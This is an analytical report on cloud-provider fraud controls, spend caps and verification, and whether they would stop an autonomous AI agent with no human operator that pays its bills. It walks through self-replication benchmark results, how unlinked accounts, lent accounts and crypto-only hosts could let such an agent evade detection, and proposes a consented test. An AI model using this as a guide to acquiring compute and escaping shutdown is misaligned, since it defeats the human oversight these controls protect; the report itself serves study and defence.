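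An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself. DigitalOcean's *Spend Alerts* says that an alert budget is not a spending cap, though customers can choose to have some keys for AI models paused. Google has gone further with spend caps, which Nambi announced together with the early alerts. A customer can set a monthly cap on one service in one project. When spending reaches the cap, Google blocks further paid use of that service, and for AI services the block starts within minutes. It stays until the customer lifts it and doesn't affect anything else.

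### Bills run up on stolen keys

Several Gemini API customers say they received large bills after somebody stole their API key, the secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge. No independent source has confirmed the amounts.

The largest bill went to a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month. In 48 hours in February 2026, a thief used their stolen API key to run up $82,314.44 in charges for Google's text and image models, as much as the developers would normally spend in 38 years. They said that the bill would bankrupt them and that Google had not offered to reduce it. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* and Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* both describe the case.

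A family tire shop in Brazil got a bill of about $14,000 after an attack. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner complains that an automated warning about suspicious activity came two hours after the attack, and that the billing data took ten hours to appear. The warning evidently did not depend on the billing data, so Google must have a faster way to detect suspicious activity.

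*Urgent* describes a charge of $4,897.03 within 48 hours to a customer whose charges were usually about $3. Google then suspended the project. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, the thief used a key that the customer had created for Google Maps in 2018. The customer had been waiting more than two months for a decision about the bill. Both this customer and the tire shop blame Google for letting an old key give access to Gemini.

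These reports give only a rough idea of how fast providers react. Customers whose stolen keys were blocked within minutes would have had little reason to post about it, so the reports probably make Google's checks look worse than they are.

Google announced spend caps for individual Gemini API projects in March 2026, about a month after the theft in Mexico (Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). A cap the customer chooses can protect them much better than Google's own ceilings, which depend on how much Google trusts the customer to pay and have little to do with how much the customer needs. Somebody who spends $180 a month, for example, will have paid more than $1,000 by the sixth month and will qualify for a ceiling of at least $20,000. If the developers had set a $500 cap, the thief would have reached it within 20 minutes. Google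 warns that its billing data can be about ten minutes late, so at that rate the thief could have spent roughly $290 more before the cap took effect.

### The provider's own checks

AWS, Google and Microsoft publish much less about how they look for stolen accounts than about the tools they give customers. AWS does say that when it finds a customer's access key in public, for example in code on GitHub, it can restrict the user whose key leaked, blocking actions such as starting new machines. Because this check looks for the key itself, it can work before a thief has spent anything, but it can't detect a stolen key that never appeared in public.

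FOTC, a Google Cloud reseller, says its own system monitors hundreds of customers' billing accounts. A program runs at short intervals and checks daily and hourly costs, new accounts and the forecast for the month. FOTC is looking for leaked keys, hijacked accounts and cryptocurrency mining, but also for programming mistakes and unexpected growth after a customer releases new software. Any of these can produce the same jump in spending, so somebody still has to find the cause.

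Providers have a financial reason to do this even when their terms make the customer responsible for the bill, because some of these bills will end up as bad debts or chargebacks. A small company may not have $82,000 to pay, and the tire shop's owner had already filed a dispute with the bank.

### When the spike is a launch

Suppose the customer who usually spends $48 a day launches a product. Thousands of people visit the website, the software automatically starts more servers, and the day's bill is $900. This triggers the same alert that a theft would.

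An unnecessary email takes a minute of the customer's time. Google has a feedback option that lets the customer confirm the anomaly but mark the increase as expected. Suspending the account automatically would be much worse, because the website would go down on the day the most people want to see it.

Whether to suspend depends on how fast the money is going. Suppose that an outage on launch day costs an honest customer $5,000, and that the owner takes a day to answer a warning. The provider should suspend the account without waiting if

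chance of theft > cost of the outage / (cost of the outage + a day's stolen use)

At $900 a day, the chance of theft would have to be above 85% to justify stopping the spending before contacting the customer. At roughly $41,000 a day, the rate at which the thief in Mexico spent, 11% would be enough. A provider can therefore reasonably email the customer about a moderate jump in spending, but stop an enormous one before asking about it.

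The provider can also look at what the customer is suddenly buying. A launch mostly increases the use of services the customer already has, whereas a tire shop that has never used an AI model has no obvious reason to buy $14,000 of AI usage overnight. Pausing only the unfamiliar service would stop that theft and leave the shop's website running.

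## Would an agent that always pays be stopped?

Controls that check payment would probably not stop an agent that always pays. A provider could still refuse it at sign-up because it looks like a fraudster, link it to a previously closed account, or ask it for identity documents. No cloud provider appears to have published a test with such an agent. The best available evidence is what each control measures, what paying customers say has happened to them, and how AI agents perform on simulated tasks.

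### The agent at each control

| Control | What it measures | Does good payment satisfy it? | What could still flag the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up score | Resemblance to earlier fraudulent sign-ups | No, because the agent hasn't paid anything yet | A data-center IP address, a new email domain, a form filled in within a second |
| Link analysis | Details in common with closed or indebted accounts | No | A phone number, device or card that also appears on a closed account |
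| Card check and payment score | Whether the card works and a dispute is likely | Yes, and more so with each cleared bill | A mismatch in the billing details on the first payment |
| Rules on payment instruments | The type of card or other instrument | No | Having only a prepaid card or cryptocurrency |
| Identity check | Whether documents match the customer | Usually not, though Hetzner accepts a card prepayment instead | Having no genuine document |
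| Free-trial limits | Use of free computing | The agent can skip the trial | Nothing, if it does |
| GPU quota | Billing history, past abuse and the stated use | Mostly | A reviewer who looks for a company or a project and finds none |
| Billing thresholds and spending ceilings | Unpaid balance and total spending | Yes | Nothing, though a ceiling slows its growth |
| Anomaly alerts | Departure from the account's own past | Yes, if spending is steady | Sudden growth, but the warning goes to the agent's own mailbox |
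| Abuse reports | Harm to other people | No | Spam, attacks or complaints |

The agent's main difficulties come at the start, when the provider has no payment record to distinguish it from a thief or an honest newcomer. After it pays a few bills, its quotas and spending limits rise and its payment scores improve. From then on, the provider would mostly have to learn about the agent from a complaint or a link to another account.

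The test case leaves open how the agent pays. An ordinary card belongs to somebody whom the issuer has identified. That person either knows about the charges and can be held responsible, or doesn't know and will probably dispute them. An agent with nobody behind it therefore needs a payment method issued without identifying anyone, or one obtained under a false identity.

That narrows its choice of provider. AWS and Google Cloud limit the use of prepaid cards, and AWS doesn't list cryptocurrency as a payment method. These limits may be a bigger obstacle to this agent than any fraud score.

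### The argument that nothing would flag it

The argument goes like this:

1. Providers tune their controls to prevent financial loss.
2. The agent causes no financial loss.
3. A control tuned to prevent loss flags only customers who cause it.
4. Therefore no control flags the agent.

Providers tune most of their controls to limit financial losses, but some restrictions apply however reliably a customer pays. For example, AWS blocks outgoing email by default, Google considers past abuse when it allocates quota, and providers must follow laws on sanctions and identification.

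The agent also leaves no unpaid bills or chargebacks, but it can cause other kinds of loss, because it has to earn its money somehow. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider AI systems that earn enough to keep themselves running without human involvement. They warn that an agent trying to maximize revenue may find that illegal or semi-legal work, such as sending spam, pays better than honest work. Such an agent could pay its provider reliably while harming other people. If its victims complain, the provider may close the account even though the bills are paid.

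Customers who cause no losses can also be flagged, because a sign-up score measures resemblance to past fraud, and honest people sometimes resemble fraudsters. At the error rates used earlier, the agent would have about a 2% chance of being flagged if it looked like an average honest customer and about a 90% chance if it looked like a typical fraudster.

An agent that always pays would probably fall somewhere in between. Software that signs up from a rented server, with a new email address and no history, shares several features with fraudsters' tools. But those features are becoming weaker evidence of fraud as honest customers let agents open accounts for them, which Cloudflare already encourages.

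Once the agent has been paying for a few months, a provider loses most of its reasons to suspect it, but the agent may not get an account in the first place.

### Paying customers who say AWS suspended them

Several AWS customers say the company suspended or blocked their accounts over verification, although they weren't behind on their bills. Their claims are unverified and one-sided, and AWS doesn't discuss individual cases in public. Like the complaints about quotas, these posts can't show how often the problem occurs.

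The most detailed complaint is *Verification Team is disrupting my work .... again*, a thread on AWS's support forum by a student who also works as a freelance developer. The freelancer had used AWS for four years, claimed to have paid every invoice, and had sent AWS a bank statement with dozens of past AWS charges, an ID, utility bills, and a selfie with the ID and a physical bank card. AWS still suspended the accounts repeatedly. It sometimes said it could not verify the payment details, and at other times that an account was "related to previously closed accounts". According to the freelancer, AWS once accepted a set of documents for one account and rejected the same set for another.

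The freelancer opened a separate account for each project, paid with virtual cards and signed in from two countries. In link analysis, that looks much like someone collecting accounts. After AWS closed one of them, each new account was linked to a closed one, no matter how promptly the freelancer paid. AWS also suspended two roommates who had signed up from the same IP address, one of them on a first AWS account. If the story is accurate, AWS probably acted because the accounts were linked, not because of a problem with payment.

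In another case, CloudHopper42 says in *How to Handle AWS Verification When Using a Virtual Prepaid Card?* that a start-up's service had been offline for 14 days and was losing thousands of dollars a day. AWS had received the incorporation papers, a utility bill and the card's transaction history, but wanted a bank statement, which a virtual prepaid card doesn't come with. The post is anonymous and survives only as a copy on another website, so it is weaker evidence than the freelancer's thread, where an AWS employee replied and passed the complaint on.

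*AWS account verification keeps getting rejected* concerns identity alone. AWS asked the owner of a US-registered company, who lives abroad, for the company's name, address, phone number, description, registration, tax form, bank details and website. The owner sent the registration, a letter confirming the tax number, a business bank statement and a tax form for foreigners, but AWS kept refusing them without explaining what was wrong. Being able to pay wouldn't give an agent any of the things AWS asked for, except perhaps the bank details.

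If even one of these complaints is accurate, paying reliably isn't enough to keep an AWS account open. The freelancer says that AWS eventually restored every suspended account after many messages and documents. An agent with no person behind it couldn't truthfully send those documents, so verification could stop it where a fraud score alone would not. But the freelancer's experience shows that verification can also take up a lot of an innocent customer's time.

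The same person reports passing verification at Azure, Google Cloud, DigitalOcean and Hetzner, mostly within minutes or hours. An agent that AWS rejected might also be accepted by another provider.

### What AI agents can do

An agent must also be able to open an account and keep its servers running. *RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested seven leading models on skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. The test suite has 20 families of tasks, and the institute gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

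The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which makes it easier to reach than it sounds. If a model succeeds at a task in only 7% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its score is

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 52%

A benchmark doesn't penalize an agent for nine failed attempts, but on a real sign-up page those attempts may all come from one device or IP address, and a velocity limit could stop the agent well before the tenth.

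The models were good at renting computers. They navigated providers' websites, picked machines of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency payments. One task was to sign up for AWS, with simulated confirmation by email and text message. But the institute used simulated cloud and payment services where it could, and a simulated sign-up page lacks a real provider's years of data on fraudulent accounts. Success on this task is evidence that a model can complete the sign-up steps, but only weak evidence that AWS would let it keep the account.

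Every model failed the identity check, which involved a photo ID and a matching selfie. The institute concluded that the models would have serious difficulty using ordinary financial services without human help. It also expected later models to do much better at the identity check, because image generation had improved since its tests. On other tasks, a few models failed because they noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or because they skipped steps that seemed unethical.

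The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows that on 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These two were best at simplified versions of obtaining computing and money, and weaker at installing copies of themselves on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

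The institute nevertheless judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simpler than the real ones, and an agent would have to complete several in a row without being noticed. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass them all only about 13% of the time. The institute had also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being asked.

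Those results cover models released up to October 2025 and don't include a separate figure for the identity check. Later models are considerably more capable. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing mainly for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cite an April 2026 test in which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. The network was small and weakly defended, and breaking into it is different from renting a server. But the result suggests that long sequences of steps are much less of an obstacle than they were in 2025.

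A capable agent might break into other people's machines instead of renting its own, so it would not have to sign up with a provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) deals with models that spread this way.

The assumption that the agent can always pay is also largely untested. Qu, Zhao and colleagues found limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long. They cite a 2025 test in which even leading agents completed only about 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, though later models may well do better. They also mention one person's agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, a rate of about $870 a month before costs. Renting a GPU that can run one of the smaller capable open models costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 a month, so the blog's income might barely have covered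 it. An agent that starts with somebody else's money can pay for a while without earning anything.

### Ten agents among 100,000 sign-ups

These agents would be very rare, so a provider that tried to detect them would mostly flag other customers. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 monthly sign-ups in the earlier example are agents with no accountable operator. A detector as good as the fraud score, flagging 90% of the agents and 2% of everybody else, would flag 9 agents and about 2,000 other customers, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

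Even that is optimistic, because a provider can't train a detector on agents it has never identified. It would probably have to rely on its existing fraud score, and the agents might score no worse than honest customers.

| Detector | Agents flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stand out as clearly as fraudsters do | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Agents look like honest customers | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.01% |
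| Agents stand out, and an independent second test with the same error rates confirms the flag | 8.1 | 40 | 17% |

In the middle case, the provider would flag one such agent every five months and would have no particular reason to notice that it was an agent.

For half of its flags to be correct, a single test could wrongly flag at most about one in 11,000 ordinary customers. No sign-up signal discussed so far comes close to that error rate. Adding a second test helps a great deal, but only if it provides new information, as an identity document does.

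Reviewing the 2,009 flags in the best single-test case takes about 335 hours at ten minutes each and costs $13,400 at $40 an hour. If the reviewers recognized all nine agents, that would be roughly $1,500 per agent, which is cheap if even one of them would otherwise have attacked a hospital. But the provider would be spending that money to remove a paying customer. An agent that runs one GPU at $2 an hour brings in about $860 of gross profit a month at the 60% margin used earlier.

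Losing honest customers would cost the provider more than paying reviewers. If it asked everyone it flagged for documents and 10% of the honest ones gave up, it would lose about 200 customers worth $720 a year each. That is $144,000 a year, or $16,000 per agent. A provider is unlikely to pay this voluntarily unless it expects to be blamed for harm the agents cause.

### A lent account

The agent considered so far has had no person helping it. If someone willingly lends it an account, that person can truthfully pass every card and identity check.

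The provider might notice if an old account changed hands. If the agent has run the account since it was opened, there is no such change, and its chance of being flagged is close to an honest customer's.

The provider could contact the lender and ask what the servers do and who else has access. Some lenders would tell the truth, if only because they see nothing wrong with the arrangement. It might be more useful to ask the account holder to log in and pause a server. That would show that a person can still switch the agent off, which an identity document doesn't show. Pausing a server would annoy honest customers and could interrupt their business, so the request makes sense only when the provider already has a reason to worry.

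### A provider that takes cryptocurrency in advance

At the other extreme, a small host sells servers for cryptocurrency and asks only for an email address. The only other check may be the payment company's screening of wallets, if it does any. A new wallet holding honestly earned money would pass that screening.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues expect self-supporting agents to depend on such services, because an agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account. They note that some companies already accept cryptocurrency for access to AI models. They suggest that governments focus on the environment agents operate in, for example by monitoring unusual patterns in how software rents servers, making fully automated participation more expensive, or requiring a human at sensitive points.

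A host could do some of this itself by starting each new customer with one small machine, restricting outgoing mail and scanning of other networks, and adding capacity slowly. It wouldn't need to know whether the customer is a person, and these steps would also limit the damage from human criminals. But if its competitors didn't do the same, the host might lose honest customers who are in a hurry.

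### Many copies

An agent that opens many accounts is much easier to find than one that opens a single account. If each account independently has a 2% chance of being flagged, the chance that the provider flags at least one of *n* accounts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

For 50 accounts this is 64%. If the accounts share a wallet, device fingerprint or recovery email, one confirmed case can lead the provider to the other 49. If they have nothing in common, the provider closes only that account and the rest keep running.

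Copies of one program also tend to behave alike, as PurpleUrchin's accounts did. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that AI agents may vary their behavior much more than ordinary malware does and keep their activity too low to trigger an anomaly alert. They recommend focusing on what an agent can't easily change, such as the tools it uses and the steps it has to take, instead of IP addresses, which it can replace within minutes.

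Qu, Zhao and colleagues give a simple condition for when closing accounts is not enough. A population of copies persists if

rate of new copies > rate at which others shut copies down

Suppose each copy starts another one every 30 days on average, and providers close each copy's account after an average of 60 days. The population then doubles about every 42 days. If providers instead close accounts after an average of 20 days, the population halves about every 42 days.

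Slow quota growth is useful against a paying agent even if the provider never suspects it. If new accounts have to pay bills for two months before they get a GPU, a copy of the agent that needs its own GPU can't use a new account until then. The agent can avoid the wait by running several copies in one established account with a growing quota, but then the provider can shut them all down by closing that account.

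### What closing one account would achieve

When a provider closes an account, the agent loses its servers, any data it hasn't copied elsewhere, and possibly its unused credit. An agent that depends on a single host can stop, even if it has plenty of money left. If it has a copy running with another provider, or can open an account there in time, it keeps running and loses some work and a few dollars.

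An agent that applies to several providers is much more likely to be accepted by at least one of them than by a particular one. If ten providers each had a 90% chance of refusing the agent, independently of each other, it would get at least one account 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice the decisions aren't independent, because several providers may buy scores from the same company. That makes a string of refusals more likely, but it also means whatever gets the agent accepted at one provider may work at others.

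Qu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that control by cloud providers, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence". That seems right as long as a few hosts accept customers without checking them, but reducing the number of such agents would still be worthwhile. Closing an account also interrupts any harm the agent was doing from that account's servers, and may give investigators its software, its payment records and the addresses it was communicating with.

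Providers could address this by sharing what they find. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that an attack spread over several AI models and cloud companies may leave no single company with enough evidence to recognize it. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would collect signals from AI developers, cloud providers and similar companies, analyze them together and help coordinate a response. They also want companies to publish alerts in a standard format, covering which models an attacker used, how the agents worked together and how much of the operation was automated.

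They give cloud providers two other jobs. Providers can run decoys, called honeypots, that look like vulnerable systems and record how attackers behave. AWS already has a large network of them, which providers could adapt to tell AI agents from people and ordinary malware. Providers can also support verifiable identifiers for agents, though the proposal mainly concerns agents that connect to critical infrastructure, not ones that rent a server. Most of these measures would detect agents that attack somebody, so an agent that pays its bills and harms nobody would give the exchange very little to analyze.

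Sharing signals also spreads mistakes. If the provider in the example sent all its flags to competitors, about 2,000 ordinary customers could have trouble with those companies too because of nine agents. The freelancer whom AWS suspended could still work with four other companies. Providers should therefore share confirmed cases, with the evidence, and give customers a way to challenge them. Unconfirmed scores from sign-up pages are much less useful to other companies.

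### Testing it with a provider's permission

A proper test would need a provider's written consent and a research team that takes responsibility for everything the agents do. The AI Security Institute named complete tests in realistic security environments as a next step after RepliBench. For cloud accounts, such a test should examine whether an agent can complete the sign-up separately from whether the controls would stop it if it could, because a simple trial would mix up the two. Researchers can answer the second question without waiting for a more capable agent by filling in the forms themselves and then letting the agent run the account.

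The provider would have to create the test identities, so that nobody forges documents or deceives an outside bank. A few of its managers would know about the test, but the staff who review accounts would not. There should be at least three groups of accounts, with similar orders and equally good payments:

| Group | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary customers with a verifiable identity | How often the controls flag good customers anyway |
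| Agents with a named company responsible for them | Whether the controls react to automation |
| Agents whose accounts have no verifiable person or company | Whether the controls react to the missing operator |

Comparing suspension rates between groups matters more than counting suspensions, because a provider that suspends 10% of accounts in every group hasn't detected the agents.

For each account, the researchers should record which control flagged it, on which day and why, how much computing it had used by then, and what the reviewer thought the problem was. A provider that refuses an agent because it suspects a stolen card has stopped that agent, but perhaps only by luck, and may accept the next one that pays differently. When the provider closes an account, the researchers should also measure how many linked accounts the provider finds and whether the agent's work stops.

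Even if the provider flagged none of 30 agent accounts, the true flagging rate could still be almost 10%. The test needs about 140 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate from a 2% rate. If one research budget visibly paid for all of them, link analysis might connect them for that reason alone, so the provider would have to give them separate payment records. The test should also last several billing cycles, because the agent's advantage is supposed to grow with every bill it pays.

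To keep the test safe, each account would need a spending cap, tight limits on network access and a way for the researchers to shut it down immediately. The agents shouldn't send mail to real people or touch other companies' systems. With these limits, the test wouldn't produce real abuse reports, which are probably the most important control against a customer who pays. Researchers could partly make up for this by sending the provider simulated complaints about some of the accounts and timing its response. They could then publish how often each control worked, without revealing how any account got past it.

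A provider could also look for such agents among its existing customers by checking who operates a random sample of paid-up accounts. If one account in 10,000 had no accountable operator, the provider would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checks would have to be thorough enough to detect false identities, and they would still miss accounts that people had willingly lent to an agent.
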